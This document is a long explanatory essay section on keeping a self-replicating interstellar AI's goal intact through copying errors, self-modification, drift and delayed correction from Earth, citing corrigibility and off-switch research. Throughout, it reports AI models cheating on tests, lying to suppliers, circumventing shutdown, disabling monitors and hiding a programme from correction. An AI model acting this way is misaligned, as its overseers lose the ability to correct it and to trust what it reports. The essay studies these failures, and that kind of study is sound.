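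But a machine that can work out what people meant isn't necessarily built to pursue it. In the expected-utility formula, the machine's knowledge enters through the probabilities $P(h \text{ if } a)$, and its goal enters through $U(h)$. A better understanding of people improves the probabilities but leaves $U(h)$ unchanged. A machine that maximises headcount could predict in detail how horrified its designers would be by the redesigned residents, but this prediction would change its plans only if the horror affected the headcount, which it wouldn't from 10 light-years away.

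Designers could instead define $U$ in terms of what people want, so that better understanding would lead to better goals. Inverse reward design, for example, treats the written goal as evidence of what its designers intended. Designers would have to build in this change to what the machine pursues, because greater intelligence alone would not bring it about.

Current models already show a gap between what they understand and what they do. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes similar behaviour in AISI's broader tests of cheating, where GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI adds that nobody had prompted any model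 to cheat, and that its figures are probably underestimates because its automated monitor can miss cases.

Capability still matters because trainers cannot teach a machine to follow an intention it cannot understand. The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table suggest that training can bring behavior closer to what people meant, at least on the kinds of task that trainers and testers thought of. But rates would also fall if models were getting better at spotting tests, and outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the improvement comes from each.

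AISI also warns, according to The Decoder, that the harm from cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate would be high for a machine that works unsupervised for centuries. If a colonization system had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, and the opportunities were independent, it would be more likely than not to have cheated at least once by the hundredth.

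## Whether the goal survives copying, repair and self-modification

Suppose the designers of the example mission caught every hidden error, and the probe that arrives in year 100 pursues exactly what they intended. It will soon change as it replaces worn parts, improves its own software and builds the next probes. Goal drift is an unintended change in what the system, or its line of successors, pursues. Damage or a copying error could alter the goal, the machine could rewrite it deliberately, or new experience could lead the machine to apply the same words differently. Researchers' knowledge of copying comes from coding theory and a simple model of deteriorating probes. They have proved theorems about deliberate rewriting, but have so far observed the effects of experience only in tests of present AI systems.

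### Damage and copying errors

In Vernor Vinge's story "Long Shot" (1972), which Hein and Baxter retell, an AI carries human embryos to Alpha Centauri on a voyage of 10,000 years. Its components fail until it forgets what the mission is for, and only a backup memory lets it continue and nurture the embryos.

Backups work extremely well if they fail independently. If a specification fills one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and radiation or wear has a one in a million chance $p$ of flipping any given bit in a year, a single copy picks up about 8,000 wrong bits in the first year. With three copies, the machine can compare them once a year and reset any bit that disagrees with the other two. A given bit then ends up wrong only if it flips in at least two copies in the same year, which has a probability of about $3p^2$, or three in a trillion.

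| Copies | Wrong bits after 1 year | After a million years | After a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | about 3.5 billion | about 4 billion |
| 3 | 0.024 | 24,000 | about 4 billion |
| 5 | 0.00000008 | 0.08 | 80,000 |
| 7 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 |
| 9 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ |

Error-correcting codes achieve similar protection with less storage. The Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular set of three data bits contains an odd number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one, and the machine flips it back. A new probe can also compute a 256-bit checksum of its specification and compare it with the original checksum before it begins operating. A randomly damaged file would pass that test about once in 10⁷⁷ tries.

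Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman build on this kind of protection in "AGI and Lock-In" (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do all the work an institution needs to survive, would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Instead of a text, the stored goal could be a complete emulation of a human mind, or an AI built to judge new cases, which later machines could run and consult. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that people have already learned how to give an AI the goal they intend.

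Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about self-replicating probes. He argues that they would deteriorate from one generation to the next until they could no longer reproduce, and that this could explain why nobody has found an alien probe in the asteroid belt. The two arguments look contradictory, but they concern different halves of replication. In the theory that Hein and Baxter take from John von Neumann, a replicating system has one machine, $M_a$, that copies the instructions $I$, and another, $M_b$, that follows them to build both machines:

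$$I + M_a \to I \qquad\qquad I + M_b \to M_a + M_b$$

The goal function is part of $I$, and error correction protects it. The errors Kowald describes arise in $M_b$, where machines cut, weld and solder slightly inaccurately, and the resulting parts make the next generation of parts. He stresses that these errors can occur "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers.

His model assumes that each generation works 95% as well as the one before, so after $n$ generations a probe's quality is $S = 0.95^n$. A probe needs $425/(S - 0.1)$ years to replicate, which is 500 years for the first generation and grows without limit as quality approaches 10%. If the stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes travel at 1% of light speed, they cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000. After 45 generations the quality drops below 10% and the expansion stops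 225 light-years from home.

The breakdown follows from the assumption that every generation loses 5% and nothing restores it. Living cells face the same problem, because ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, are partly made of proteins themselves. Biologists who modelled this found that errors can either level off or keep growing. Suppose each generation of machines inherits $b$ times its parent's error rate and adds 1% of new errors. If $b$ is 0.5, the error rate settles at 2%. If $b$ is 1.1, because faulty tools introduce further faults, the error rate passes 50% by the 19th generation.

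Kowald agrees that engineers could build a probe on the safe side of this threshold, but argues that they wouldn't bother. High precision means more rejected parts, more inspection and slower replication, while people with finite lives want results soon and gain little from stars that a probe reaches after 40,000 years. This may be true of a survey probe, but it is less convincing for the example mission, whose designers have already accepted that they will die before the first settlement exists. Some of the precision also takes little extra work. A probe can check its measuring tools against the wavelength of light from a chosen kind of atom, which doesn't wear out, instead of against its parent's tools.

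Materials may be a harder limit. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), a metallurgist suspects that the real constraints are the ageing of materials and the difficulty of carrying out every step of manufacture, from raw rock to finished parts, without supplies from Earth. He asks, for instance, whether anyone has a credible way to make electrical insulation and chip packaging from inorganic materials alone.

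Bad hardware would usually disable a probe rather than change its goal. But $M_b$ also builds the memory chips and the circuits that compare the copies. If poor manufacturing raised the yearly chance of a flipped bit from one in a million to one in a thousand, even nine copies would pick up an error about once every thousand years. Extra copies also don't help if they all fail together, as when a single software bug overwrites all nine.

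### A hundred billion chances to fail

A failure rate that is negligible for one machine may matter across a galaxy of them. If each system has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending up with a changed goal, 100 billion systems would produce about 100 failures. The chance of no failures is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. To be 99% sure of none, the designers would need a failure rate of one in 10 trillion per system.

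That count leaves out inherited errors. If the number of systems doubles with each generation, reaching 100 billion takes about 37 generations. A system in the last generation has a changed goal if an error occurred at any of the 37 steps in its ancestry, so the expected number of systems with changed goals is about 3,700.

A changed goal might also spread faster than the original. A variant that no longer aims for thriving settlements could put all its metal into probes and launch three while its siblings launch two. After 17 generations, it would have almost 1,000 times as many descendants as an unchanged sibling. But the variant needs unclaimed stars to spread, and most failures would occur in the last few generations, when the most systems exist and few unclaimed stars remain. An early failure would do far more damage, but the chance of one among the first 1,000 systems is only one in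 a million. A cap on replication would reduce all these numbers.

### Why a machine might keep its goal

Error correction does not stop a machine from changing its goal on purpose. The version of Hein and Baxter's Philosopher probe that could rewrite its own goals would run on a Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. One part of the program acts in the world. The other searches for a mathematical proof that a change to the program's code would increase its expected lifetime reward, and makes the change if it finds one. This part can rewrite any of the code, including the proof searcher and the utility function.

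*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that a Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the present one. A probe built this way that values thriving settlements could adopt a faster way to design greenhouses, but it would have no reason to start valuing empty settlements. The probe might not change much, since proving that a new way of raising children will make them happier is far harder than proving that a new sorting program is faster.

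The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued more generally in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent machine has a reason to protect its goal from change, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the machine's future versions also work towards it. Some bargains are exceptions. If a neighbouring machine offered nine star systems in return for a small change to the goal, accepting might produce more of what the machine already values.

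Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. They consider an agent that can rewrite its goal function at any step, and show that its behaviour depends on how it evaluates the future. At step $t$ it has a goal function $u_t$, which scores each step between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the score by $\gamma < 1$ for every step of delay. One kind of agent scores each future step with the goal function it will have by then, while another uses only its present one:

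$$E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}\right] \qquad\text{or}\qquad E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t\right]$$

An agent that uses the first formula will rewrite its goal. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program discovers that a bug in its text interface lets it replace its goal function with one that always returns 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the replacement is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the maximum for any future. The program then no longer needs to win games, but it does need to stop people from changing the function back.

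The second formula covers two different agents, because the agent also has to predict what it will do after a rewrite.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Predicts its future actions from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either its present or its future rules | Rewrites its goal so that everything scores 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present rules, as if nothing had changed | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
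| Realistic | Its present goal | The rules it will have after the change | Makes only harmless changes |

The realistic chess program does not change its goal, because it predicts that a version whose goal is met by any outcome would lose at chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal realistic agent behaves this way, even when its goal function includes no penalty for self-modification. Earlier work had shown only that at least one optimal agent does.

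The theorem has limits that matter for a probe. It assumes that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do. It also doesn't rule out tampering with evidence, so the chess program could keep its goal and alter the board display to show a win. And under the theorem, an agent keeps a bad goal as firmly as a good one. If the headcount machine switched to valuing thriving, it would raise 10,000 ordinary people instead of a million redesigned ones. That is a 99% loss by its present goal, so it refuses to switch. Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents, which resist when their designers try to correct a mistake in the original goal.

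### Trusting a successor's reasoning

A machine can pass on its goal perfectly and still build a successor whose reasoning leads to disaster, so it has reason to check that reasoning first. The mathematician John Myhill proved that a machine can build a successor able to prove more theorems than it can, and that each successor can do the same, but checking a successor is harder than building one. Researchers call this the problem of tiling agents because they want each agent to approve the next, like tiles repeating across a floor.

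Suppose a probe opens a valve only if it can prove that doing so is safe, and it builds a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The probe can't list every valve the successor will encounter, so it needs a general guarantee before it can approve the successor. For each statement $X$, it has to prove that if the successor can prove $X$, then $X$ is true.

Löb's theorem, which Hein and Baxter use in a discussion of alien AI, implies that a consistent probe can't prove in general that whatever a successor with the same axioms concludes is true. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if $X$ is provable in this system, then $X$", it can prove $X$. A probe that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including "all valves are safe" and "0 = 1", which would make it inconsistent. Proving this about a successor with stronger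 axioms is no easier.

A probe can verify a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own. If the first probe's axioms were at level 20 and each successor's were one level weaker, the line would reach level 0 after 20 generations, and the last probe could not verify a successor. Ideally, successors would instead become better reasoners. According to Hein and Baxter, researchers have proposed several remedies.

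Löb's theorem doesn't establish Hein and Baxter's further claim that a probe could never prove a more advanced alien program safe. A weak prover can often verify a particular powerful program, such as one that has no access to the valves. It only lacks a guarantee covering everything the program might conclude. Human engineers don't have such guarantees about each other either, and rely on tests, track records and independent checks. A colonization system could do the same, but each approval would carry some small chance of error, and the risk would accumulate over a long line of successors.

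### What experience does to a goal

The theorems treat the goal function as a separate part of the machine. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an advanced AI stored its values the same way, it would be hard to be sure that new experiences would never change them. Current language models receive their goals as text, and several groups have tested how well they keep to those goals.

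Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model was told to pursue one goal, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. It then received news stories and emails that encouraged the other goal but contained no order to switch. On a scale from 0 (no drift from the stated goal) to 1 (complete drift), the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the stated goal was profit. A blunter instruction to pursue that goal alone reduced drift considerably.

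Even with the blunter instruction, most of the models struggled when they had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested in the wrong companies in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it had bought. Failing to undo old decisions was generally a bigger problem than making new bad ones. A Founder that spends its first 30 years building foundries for a later settlement would have to make a similar switch.

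Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the phase but replaced the model's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

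They advised against using the test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for the best one. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed that newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps of the original pressure. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and gave them its record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the stock-trading tests. In the longest one, several models put new money into the right companies but kept the wrong shares GPT-4o mini had bought.

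In a line of probes, each new probe would receive its parent's records along with its goal, so it could continue its parent's mistakes even if every bit of the goal file were correct. However, Menon and colleagues ran a similar test in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of inherited records varied a great deal between the two environments.

The latest agents keep to a task for much longer. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built video games over several hours and around a thousand calls to a model. The software repeatedly compressed their record of earlier work, but none of them lost track of the game they had to build. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end (91.4% instead of 100%), but all its work still served the goal. Most departures came from additions to the task that were approved after the agent wrote its plan.

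In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and handle complaints. It produces 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), several hundred times as much text as in the investment tests. The best models show no decline during the year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. The model had read a paper about the test, treated bankrupt suppliers and unhappy customers as traps, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

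These models kept the same goal for a year, and some of them lied in pursuit of it. Under their instructions, only their final bank balance would count. Claude Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a list of prices it claimed to have paid before, each about 20% below the true figure. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. A machine that pursued an incomplete goal this steadily for a thousand years would show no drift, but its goal would still be incomplete.

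Agents that store lessons from their work and reuse them seem to be less stable. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents in a simulated household that learned only from harmless tasks. Soon after they began learning, they became more likely to carry out harmful instructions, and none returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, they kept getting worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports an agent whose safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed, so the designers of a probe could watch a similar trial for 59 rounds and see nothing wrong. *SEABench* (2026) tests for the same kind of problem by comparing an agent before and after it updates its own instruction files.

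It can also be unclear whether a change counts as drift. A Founder might stop building surface towns because of the first earthquake, which is adaptation, or because empty habitats are easier to maintain, which is drift. An outside observer might see the same empty plain either way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says that testers still lack an agreed criterion for telling the two apart. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score would combine. An agent may forget its goal, or it may keep the goal but lose track of what the goal refers to. Reminding a Founder to protect the settlers would fix the first failure but not the second, in which the Founder might still protect "the settlers" but apply the word only to people on a list from year 120.

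### Sealing the goal or leaving it open

Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways to prevent drift even if individual AIs sometimes change. For any important decision, an institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its judgement. It could also start several copies, brief each one differently, and have them debate. A majority vote would cancel out random changes, and frequent resets would stop small changes from building up. An especially cautious institution could forbid lines of thought that might alter its values, even if that ended all progress in philosophy. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

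A colonization system could use most of these methods within one star system, where messages take hours, but between settlements 10 light-years apart, each round of a debate would take 20 years. Voting also fails if all the copies learn the same wrong lesson from similar experience, so it matters that each copy receives its information differently.

The bigger problem is that a fresh copy from launch reflects the judgement of the people who launched it. Suppose the designers defined people as those whose genomes closely matched the human genome of their own time, and by year 600 the settlers have altered themselves to cope with the local gravity. A machine that had lived with them for centuries might still classify them as people. The fresh copy would overrule it, and the institution would record this as a successful correction of drift.

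A simple model shows what the designers are trading off. Suppose they are 70% confident that the goal is right. If they seal it, the chance that it is right stays at 70% for ever. If they leave it open, each generation has a probability $c$ of correcting a wrong goal and a probability $s$ of spoiling a right one. In the long run, the chance that the goal is right becomes

$$\frac{c}{c+s}$$

whatever it was at launch. With a 5% chance of correction and a 1% chance of spoiling, it rises to 83%, so openness is better. If both are 1%, it falls to 50%, and sealing is better. The designers should leave the goal open only if $c$ is more than 7/3 times $s$. If they were 99% confident in the goal, $c$ would have to be more than 99 times $s$.

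Their confidence is hard to trust, as the long acceptance of slavery shows. The model also assumes that a correction differs from any other change. A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, can't use its goal function to tell them apart, because any change that would improve its behaviour counts as a loss under its current goal. The standard for judging a correction would have to come from outside that function, for instance from the settlers or from people on Earth.

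## Sending corrections across interstellar distances

If the machine in the example mission has a mistake in its goal, people on Earth, 10 light-years away, are the obvious candidates to correct it. Nobody has corrected a machine at such a distance. The delays follow from physics, and the evidence on whether a machine would obey a correction comes from decision theory, game theory and tests of present AI systems.

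### One correction from start to finish

Suppose the probe pursues a large population instead of a thriving settlement. In year 130 it begins altering embryos to produce small, placid people who need little food. If everyone acted quickly, a correction would go roughly like this.

| Year | Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | The machine starts altering embryos | Nothing looks broken |
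| 135 | The change shows in the children, and a report leaves | The machine lists the change as a success, or omits it |
| 145 | The report reaches Earth | Nobody is listening, or the signal is too faint |
| 147 | People on Earth agree that this is a mistake and send an order | They disagree, take decades, or approve |
| 157 | The order arrives | It no longer fits the situation, or the machine rejects it |

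A cracked pump triggers an alarm because the designers specified how a working pump behaves, but the machine has no similar check for a wrong goal. It could truthfully report that the population is growing faster than planned and eating less. People on Earth would have to find the problem themselves, in growth charts or recordings of children at play. But the machine selects which data to send, and it can't send much because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. Voyager 1's transmitter would be about 13 million times fainter from 10 light-years away than it is now.

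People on Earth then have to decide whether the change is an error. Smaller people might be a sensible response to failing harvests. Most of those deciding were born long after the launch, and they may not share the designers' idea of thriving.

The order that arrives in year 157 is based on a report from year 135. By year 157, the oldest altered residents are in their twenties and some have children. "Stop altering embryos" doesn't specify how the machine should treat these families or which goal it should pursue instead. A useful order would have to cover several situations that nobody on Earth can see.

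A correction succeeds only if noticing, reporting, judging, replying and obeying all work. If each step works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence works 59% of the time. The failures are unlikely to be independent, however, because a wrong goal affects what the machine notices, what it reports and whether it obeys.

### How much happens before the reply

Even if Earth answers at once, 20 years pass between the report and the reply. Industry that doubles every two years grows 1,024-fold in that time, so when the reply arrives, 99.9% of the industry is newer than the report. Every two years of debate on Earth doubles the total again. This growth would eventually have to stop, but much too late to help with a 20-year delay, since a 1,000-tonne factory doubling every two years would take about a century to outweigh the dwarf planet Ceres.

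*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a more detailed example of runaway construction. It describes hypothetical machines that take Mercury apart and use the material to build solar collectors that power more digging. On the paper's assumptions, the planet is gone after about 31 years, and most of the mass goes in the last four. If a colonization system took apart a planet 10 light-years away on the same schedule, a report sent in year 27 would show the planet still mostly there. An immediate reply would arrive in year 47, about 16 years after the planet was gone.

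### Catching up with a moving probe

Designers who find a mistake soon after launch can send a correction to the probe in flight. Suppose they send it $T$ years after launch and the probe travels at speed $v$. The message arrives at time $t$, when light has covered the same distance as the probe, so $vt = c(t - T)$ and

$$t = \frac{T}{1 - v/c}.$$

| Speed of probe | Arrival of a message sent 1 year after launch | Last date to send a message that arrives before the probe reaches a star 10 light-years away |
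|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 1.1 years after launch | Year 90 |
| 50% | 2 years | Year 10 |
| 80% | 5 years | Halfway through year 3 |
| 99% | 100 years, if the probe is still moving | Day 37 |

The example mission's slow probe is therefore much easier to correct in flight than a fast one. Its designers and their successors have 90 years to improve the specification before the probe acts at the target. To get these corrections, the probe has to keep a receiver running even if its main computer is off between the stars, as it is in Hein and Baxter's design.

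The delays lengthen as the system spreads. If its frontier advances at an average of 10% of light speed, an error there in year 3,000 of the expansion happens 300 light-years away. News of it reaches Earth in year 3,300, and an immediate reply catches up with the frontier in about year 3,667.

Within the Milky Way, where gravity holds the stars together, a message can always arrive eventually. Between distant galaxies, space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. A light signal covers one light-year each year, so if expansion keeps adding more than that to the remaining distance each year, the signal never arrives. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe launched at half the speed of light can reach galaxies now up to about 4 billion light-years away, and one launched at 99% can reach about 13 billion. A probe near the edge of its range would arrive too late for any report from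 it to reach Earth.

### Why correction counts as a loss

A correction that arrives in time helps only if the machine accepts it, and a machine that judges changes by its current goal has reason to refuse. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that this holds even when the machine knows its designers intended something else.

The headcount machine's forecast is a million residents if nobody interferes and 10,000 if Earth corrects it. If an honest report leads to a correction with a probability of 80%, and hiding the embryo programme cuts this to 10%, the expected population is 208,000 with honesty and 901,000 with concealment. The machine would hide the programme even if doing so reduced the expected population under concealment by three-quarters.

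Soares and colleagues expect that penalizing a machine for deception would fail. The machine would still gain by misleading people, so it would look for ways that the designers' definition of deception didn't cover. They would rather build a machine that has no reason to look. They call a machine corrigible if it at least tolerates attempts to alter it or switch it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or reports the damage, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new machines. If a project fails to achieve this, they consider that reason enough to give it up.

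*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) calls this requirement paradoxical for a machine far more capable than people, because the machine would be accepting constraints it could overcome. It might accept them because it has the right values, but giving it those values is the original problem. It might also conclude that accepting them is a useful way to keep people's trust. That reason weakens with distance, since people on Earth could withhold little that a self-sufficient machine needs.

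Some philosophers think the worry that machines will resist being shut down goes too far. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that self-preservation may help with one of a machine's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for what people want. He also gives the example of his dog, which would prefer to eat something it has found but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent can want to continue in general and still want to stop when somebody asks. This is a fair point about obedience, but a probe that obeys commands may still learn to avoid receiving them, and it also has to keep its receiver working and tell its owners what it has found.

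Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 AI models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test by researchers at Google DeepMind, three models stopped resisting when they were told exactly how to comply. Much of the behaviour may therefore have come from unclear instructions. Each clarification takes 20 years on the example mission, compared with the seconds a supervisor might need on Earth.

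### Making the machine indifferent

Soares and colleagues model the problem as a machine with a shutdown button. The machine acts, sees whether people have pressed the button, and acts again. Its ordinary goal is $U_N$, and a second goal, $U_S$, rewards it for shutting down safely. The simplest design switches from $U_N$ to $U_S$ when somebody presses the button. If carrying on is worth 100 and shutting down 50, the machine gains by stopping people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 200, it gains by making them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

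Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to balance the two, called utility indifference. The machine's goal becomes

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

where $a_1$ is the machine's first action. The term $f$ pays the machine whatever it would have expected to gain without the press. In the example, shutting down is now worth 50 + 50 = 100, the same as carrying on. The machine won't spend anything to prevent the press or to cause it, and once somebody presses the button, it shuts down.

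The method fails for successors, the machines that the original machine builds. Suppose it can build diggers with or without receivers for stop orders. Diggers without receivers are worth 100 in normal operation, but $U_S$ values them at −1,000 if they keep digging after a stop order. Diggers with receivers are worth 99.9 in normal operation and 0 after a stop order. The term $f$ cancels the difference in $U_S$. After a stop order, the first design scores −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 and the second scores 0 + 99.9 = 99.9, so the machine leaves out the receivers. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however bad the consequences. Because the first probe or its descendants would build almost all the machines in a colonization system, this flaw would leave most of the system beyond control.

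Indifference also encourages what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss will give the machine a score of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button always means heads, and the formula gives it 10 either way. A probe with this goal might arrange for its own shutdown whenever a survey found bad news.

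It is also unclear what shutting down should mean. Soares and colleagues ask whether a system halfway through a construction project should stop its heavy machinery at once, possibly endangering people nearby, or first take the building down. Fully shutting down a system that runs a sealed settlement would cut off the settlement's air supply.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a machine whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If the person orders it to stop, the machine can infer that the action was probably bad.

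Suppose the machine is considering releasing engineered algae into the planet's ocean. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this is worth +10 to people and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If it asks a person who always decides correctly, it gets +10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, so asking is worth 7. The incentive to leave the decision to a person is the gain over the better of the other two options:

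$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\} = \min\{7,\,6\} = 6$$

The incentive can disappear when the machine becomes confident, the person makes mistakes, or the answer takes a long time. The table's last column assumes that value falls by 1% a year during a 20-year wait.

| Chance that the algae are good | Act now | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is right 90% of the time | Ask someone who is always right and wait 20 years |
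|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 8.1 |

At 70% the machine always asks, but at 99% it asks only if the person makes almost no mistakes and answers promptly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine is sometimes right to ignore a person. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. After a few decades at the target, a machine might reasonably treat people on Earth like the toddler, because they know less about the planet and their information is always out of date.

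*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to the game's assumptions can remove the machine's incentive to accept correction. The original proof assumes a single round, a rational person and advice that has no downside, and none of these holds for the example mission. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly shows that when people have limited rationality, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise treats human override as a disadvantage to any machine that is certain of its goal.

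A more basic objection is that the result assumes the designers have already built a machine that pursues what people want and treats their orders as evidence of what that is. The headcount machine has no such goal, so an order to stop gives it no relevant information. In a reply to the off-switch paper, Ryan Carey argues that obedience should depend on less than this. According to *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it might depend on one small, verified part of the program instead of a correct account of everything people might value.

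### When the machine knows more than Earth

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI helps a woman delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its program is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

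| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about the program from being asked. She refuses on version 1.0, where running it averages −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it averages +2, so the expected result is 1. If the AI instead runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, she knows that any question is about the newer program. She then agrees only on version 2.0, and the expected result rises to 1.75. So an AI that shares her goals completely, and knows that she is rational, still does best by sometimes acting without her permission.

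Garber and colleagues show that telling the person more can make the AI ask her less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks when the woman knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the full number, it runs one kind of program without asking. Better communication can have the same effect. In some cases they construct, letting the AI send one more kind of message changes its best behaviour from always asking to almost never asking.

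The problem disappears if the person observes everything the AI observes, or if the AI can tell her all of it. The AI can then always leave the decision to her at no loss. A probe with a faint radio link can't send people on Earth everything it observes, and a somewhat better link wouldn't necessarily make it consult them more.

In each of these examples, acting without permission raises the payoff that the person and the AI share. This is dangerous only if the payoff omits something people care about, which Garber and colleagues consider likely for human preferences. But such an omission is also the main reason people would want to correct the AI.

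### Designs from 2025

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that accepts changes. First, the machine gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost, which leaves it no reason to jam receivers or deceive anyone. Then the designers replace its goal with

$$R_C = Q(\text{action, refusing updates}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accepts updates}]$$

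where $Q$ is the machine's own estimate of how well the action would serve the original goal if it refused all updates, and $\delta$ is a small bonus. The bracket is 1 if the machine accepts updates and 0 if it refuses. Suppose that building a city is worth 10 if the machine refuses all orders, and 9 if it first spends time disabling its receiver. Under the new goal, building the city and accepting orders is worth 10 + $\delta$, the highest score available. The machine also considers only the score for its present choice, so it has no stake in keeping its goal for later.

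Hudson tested a version of this by giving three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs. Telling them to follow the converted goal cut this to 1%. The models still cheated about as often as before, since the method makes a machine easier to correct but leaves its original goal in place.

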